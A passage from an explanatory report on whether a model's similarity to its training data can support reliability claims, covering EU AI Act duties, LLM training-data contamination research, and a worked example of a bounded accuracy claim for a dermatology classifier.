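Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires the training, validation and test data for high-risk systems to be relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. As far as that purpose requires, the data must also reflect the geographical, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use the system. A developer could use a whole-dataset score to support a claim that the data are representative, but should also compare important groups separately, because a small group has little effect on the overall score.

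Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life, and the provider must declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. A similarity score could help show when the declared figure may no longer apply, but neither article mentions distance from the training data or allows such a score to replace testing.

These duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. It postpones the duties to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws.

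Only the OECD framework discusses similarity between individual cases in detail, so the other three rows in this comparison are inferences from what the texts require:

| Text | As a warning | As supporting evidence | As proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD framework | Yes, if the substance is outside the domain | Yes, alongside measured performance on similar substances | No |
| EASA guidance | Yes, if inputs leave the ODD | Yes, to help show that the data cover the ODD | No |
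| FDA draft guidance | Yes, as a reason to check performance | Possibly, to help show that test data represent patients | No |
| EU AI Act, Articles 10 and 15 | Possibly, as a reason to recheck declared accuracy | Possibly, to help show that data are representative | No |

### Language models and undisclosed training data

Most deployers of large language models cannot measure an input's distance to the training data, because the training text can run to trillions of words and most developers do not publish it. They can compare the input only with a proxy, such as a sample of public web pages. If the proxy contains a random 1% of the training text, a document that appeared once in that text has a 99% chance of being missing from the proxy, so even an exact copy may look new. The proxy will also lack any private questions and answers that the developer used in later training.

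A few developers publish their training data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu et al., 2025) describes a tool that searches the training text of the open OLMo models for exact matches to a model's answer. The matches can suggest where the wording came from, but they don't show that the answer is right, because the training text contains mistakes.

The relation between familiarity and performance also depends on the task. Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, studied the Pythia models, whose training text is public. They counted how often related phrases from a question and its answer appeared together in that text, and compared the counts with the probabilities the models gave to answers. The link was strongest for factual questions, and it became stronger there as the models got larger, while the models' output in translation and reasoning became more novel. A relation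 between distance and error that a developer measures on factual questions may therefore not hold for reasoning tasks.

Controlled experiments can avoid the need for a proxy. For *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025), Chengshuai Zhao and colleagues trained small language models from scratch to transform strings of letters step by step. The models were perfect on the transformations in their training data but almost always failed on new combinations of the same operations. This is clear evidence that distance from the training data can matter for reasoning, but weak evidence about large commercial models, which were trained on far more varied text.

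Overlap with the training data also inflates test scores, a problem called contamination. Suppose 200 of 1,000 test questions were in a model's training data, and the model gets 95% of those right but only 60% of the other 800. Its measured accuracy is 67%, seven points higher than its accuracy on new questions. Contamination can also distort a curve relating distance from the training data to accuracy. Copied questions raise the measured accuracy at short distances, so the curve overestimates accuracy on new questions that are similar to the training text.

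Zhang and colleagues tested for this in 2024 by writing new school mathematics problems in the style of GSM8k, a well-known public test. Some models were up to 8% less accurate on the new problems. The drop tended to be larger for models that were more likely to generate the old problems word for word. The leading models of the time showed little sign of a drop.

The size of the inflation is hard to predict from overlap alone. In *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation* (2025), Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues added translation test examples to the training data. When they included both the original sentences and their translations, scores rose by up to 30 points on BLEU, a measure that runs from 0 to 100. Adding only the originals or only the translations usually had a smaller and less consistent effect. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (Bordt and colleagues, 2025) found that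 models can forget even test examples they saw many times if they then train on enough other data.

A deployer who cannot inspect the training data should test the model on private or newly written cases from the intended use, and have an expert judge the answers. Distance to a proxy for the training data can help the deployer choose varied test cases. Because a company can update a hosted model without changing its name, the deployer should also record the exact version tested.

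### What a deployer may claim

A claim about accepted inputs should state what the deployer measured, what it assumes and when the claim ends. Here is an example for a clinic that uses a model to classify skin lesions:

> This statement covers version 2.3 of the model and version 1.1 of the similarity score, with a threshold of 0.40 that we fixed before the test. In March, dermatologists labelled 300 accepted images drawn at random from this clinic's patients. The model was wrong on 3, so with 95% confidence, its error rate on accepted images was at most 2.6%. We assume that the labels are correct, that the mix of patients and cameras stays the same, and that doctors continue to diagnose by the same rules. We do not claim this limit for any single image or particular group of patients. The claim ends if we change the model, the score, the threshold or the reference data, or if the clinic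 changes its cameras or diagnostic rules. It also ends if the monthly share of refused images falls below 3% or rises above 8%, or if a monthly audit of 100 random accepted images finds 5 or more errors. Without a new test, it expires after 12 months.

The 2.6% is the binomial limit for 3 errors in 300. It is calculated from the labelled sample alone, and the score only determines which images the model answers. The limit would still be valid if the score were unrelated to error, although the clinic would then be refusing images for no benefit. As with the disagreement bound, the stated probability does not account for the chance that an assumption is false.

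The right numbers depend on the application. A clinic where a missed cancer is the main danger should set a separate limit for missed cancers, because 300 images may include very few cancers. If the mix of patients changes with the seasons, one month's sample is too narrow.

A deployer without labels can claim much less:

> This image is farther from the training data than 95% of held-out images from familiar sources. We have not measured whether the model makes more errors at this distance.

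When an image is far from the model's training data, that may be a good enough reason for a clinic to ask a dermatologist to look at it. The clinic would not have a comparable basis for telling a patient that the model is probably right just because the image is close to the training data.
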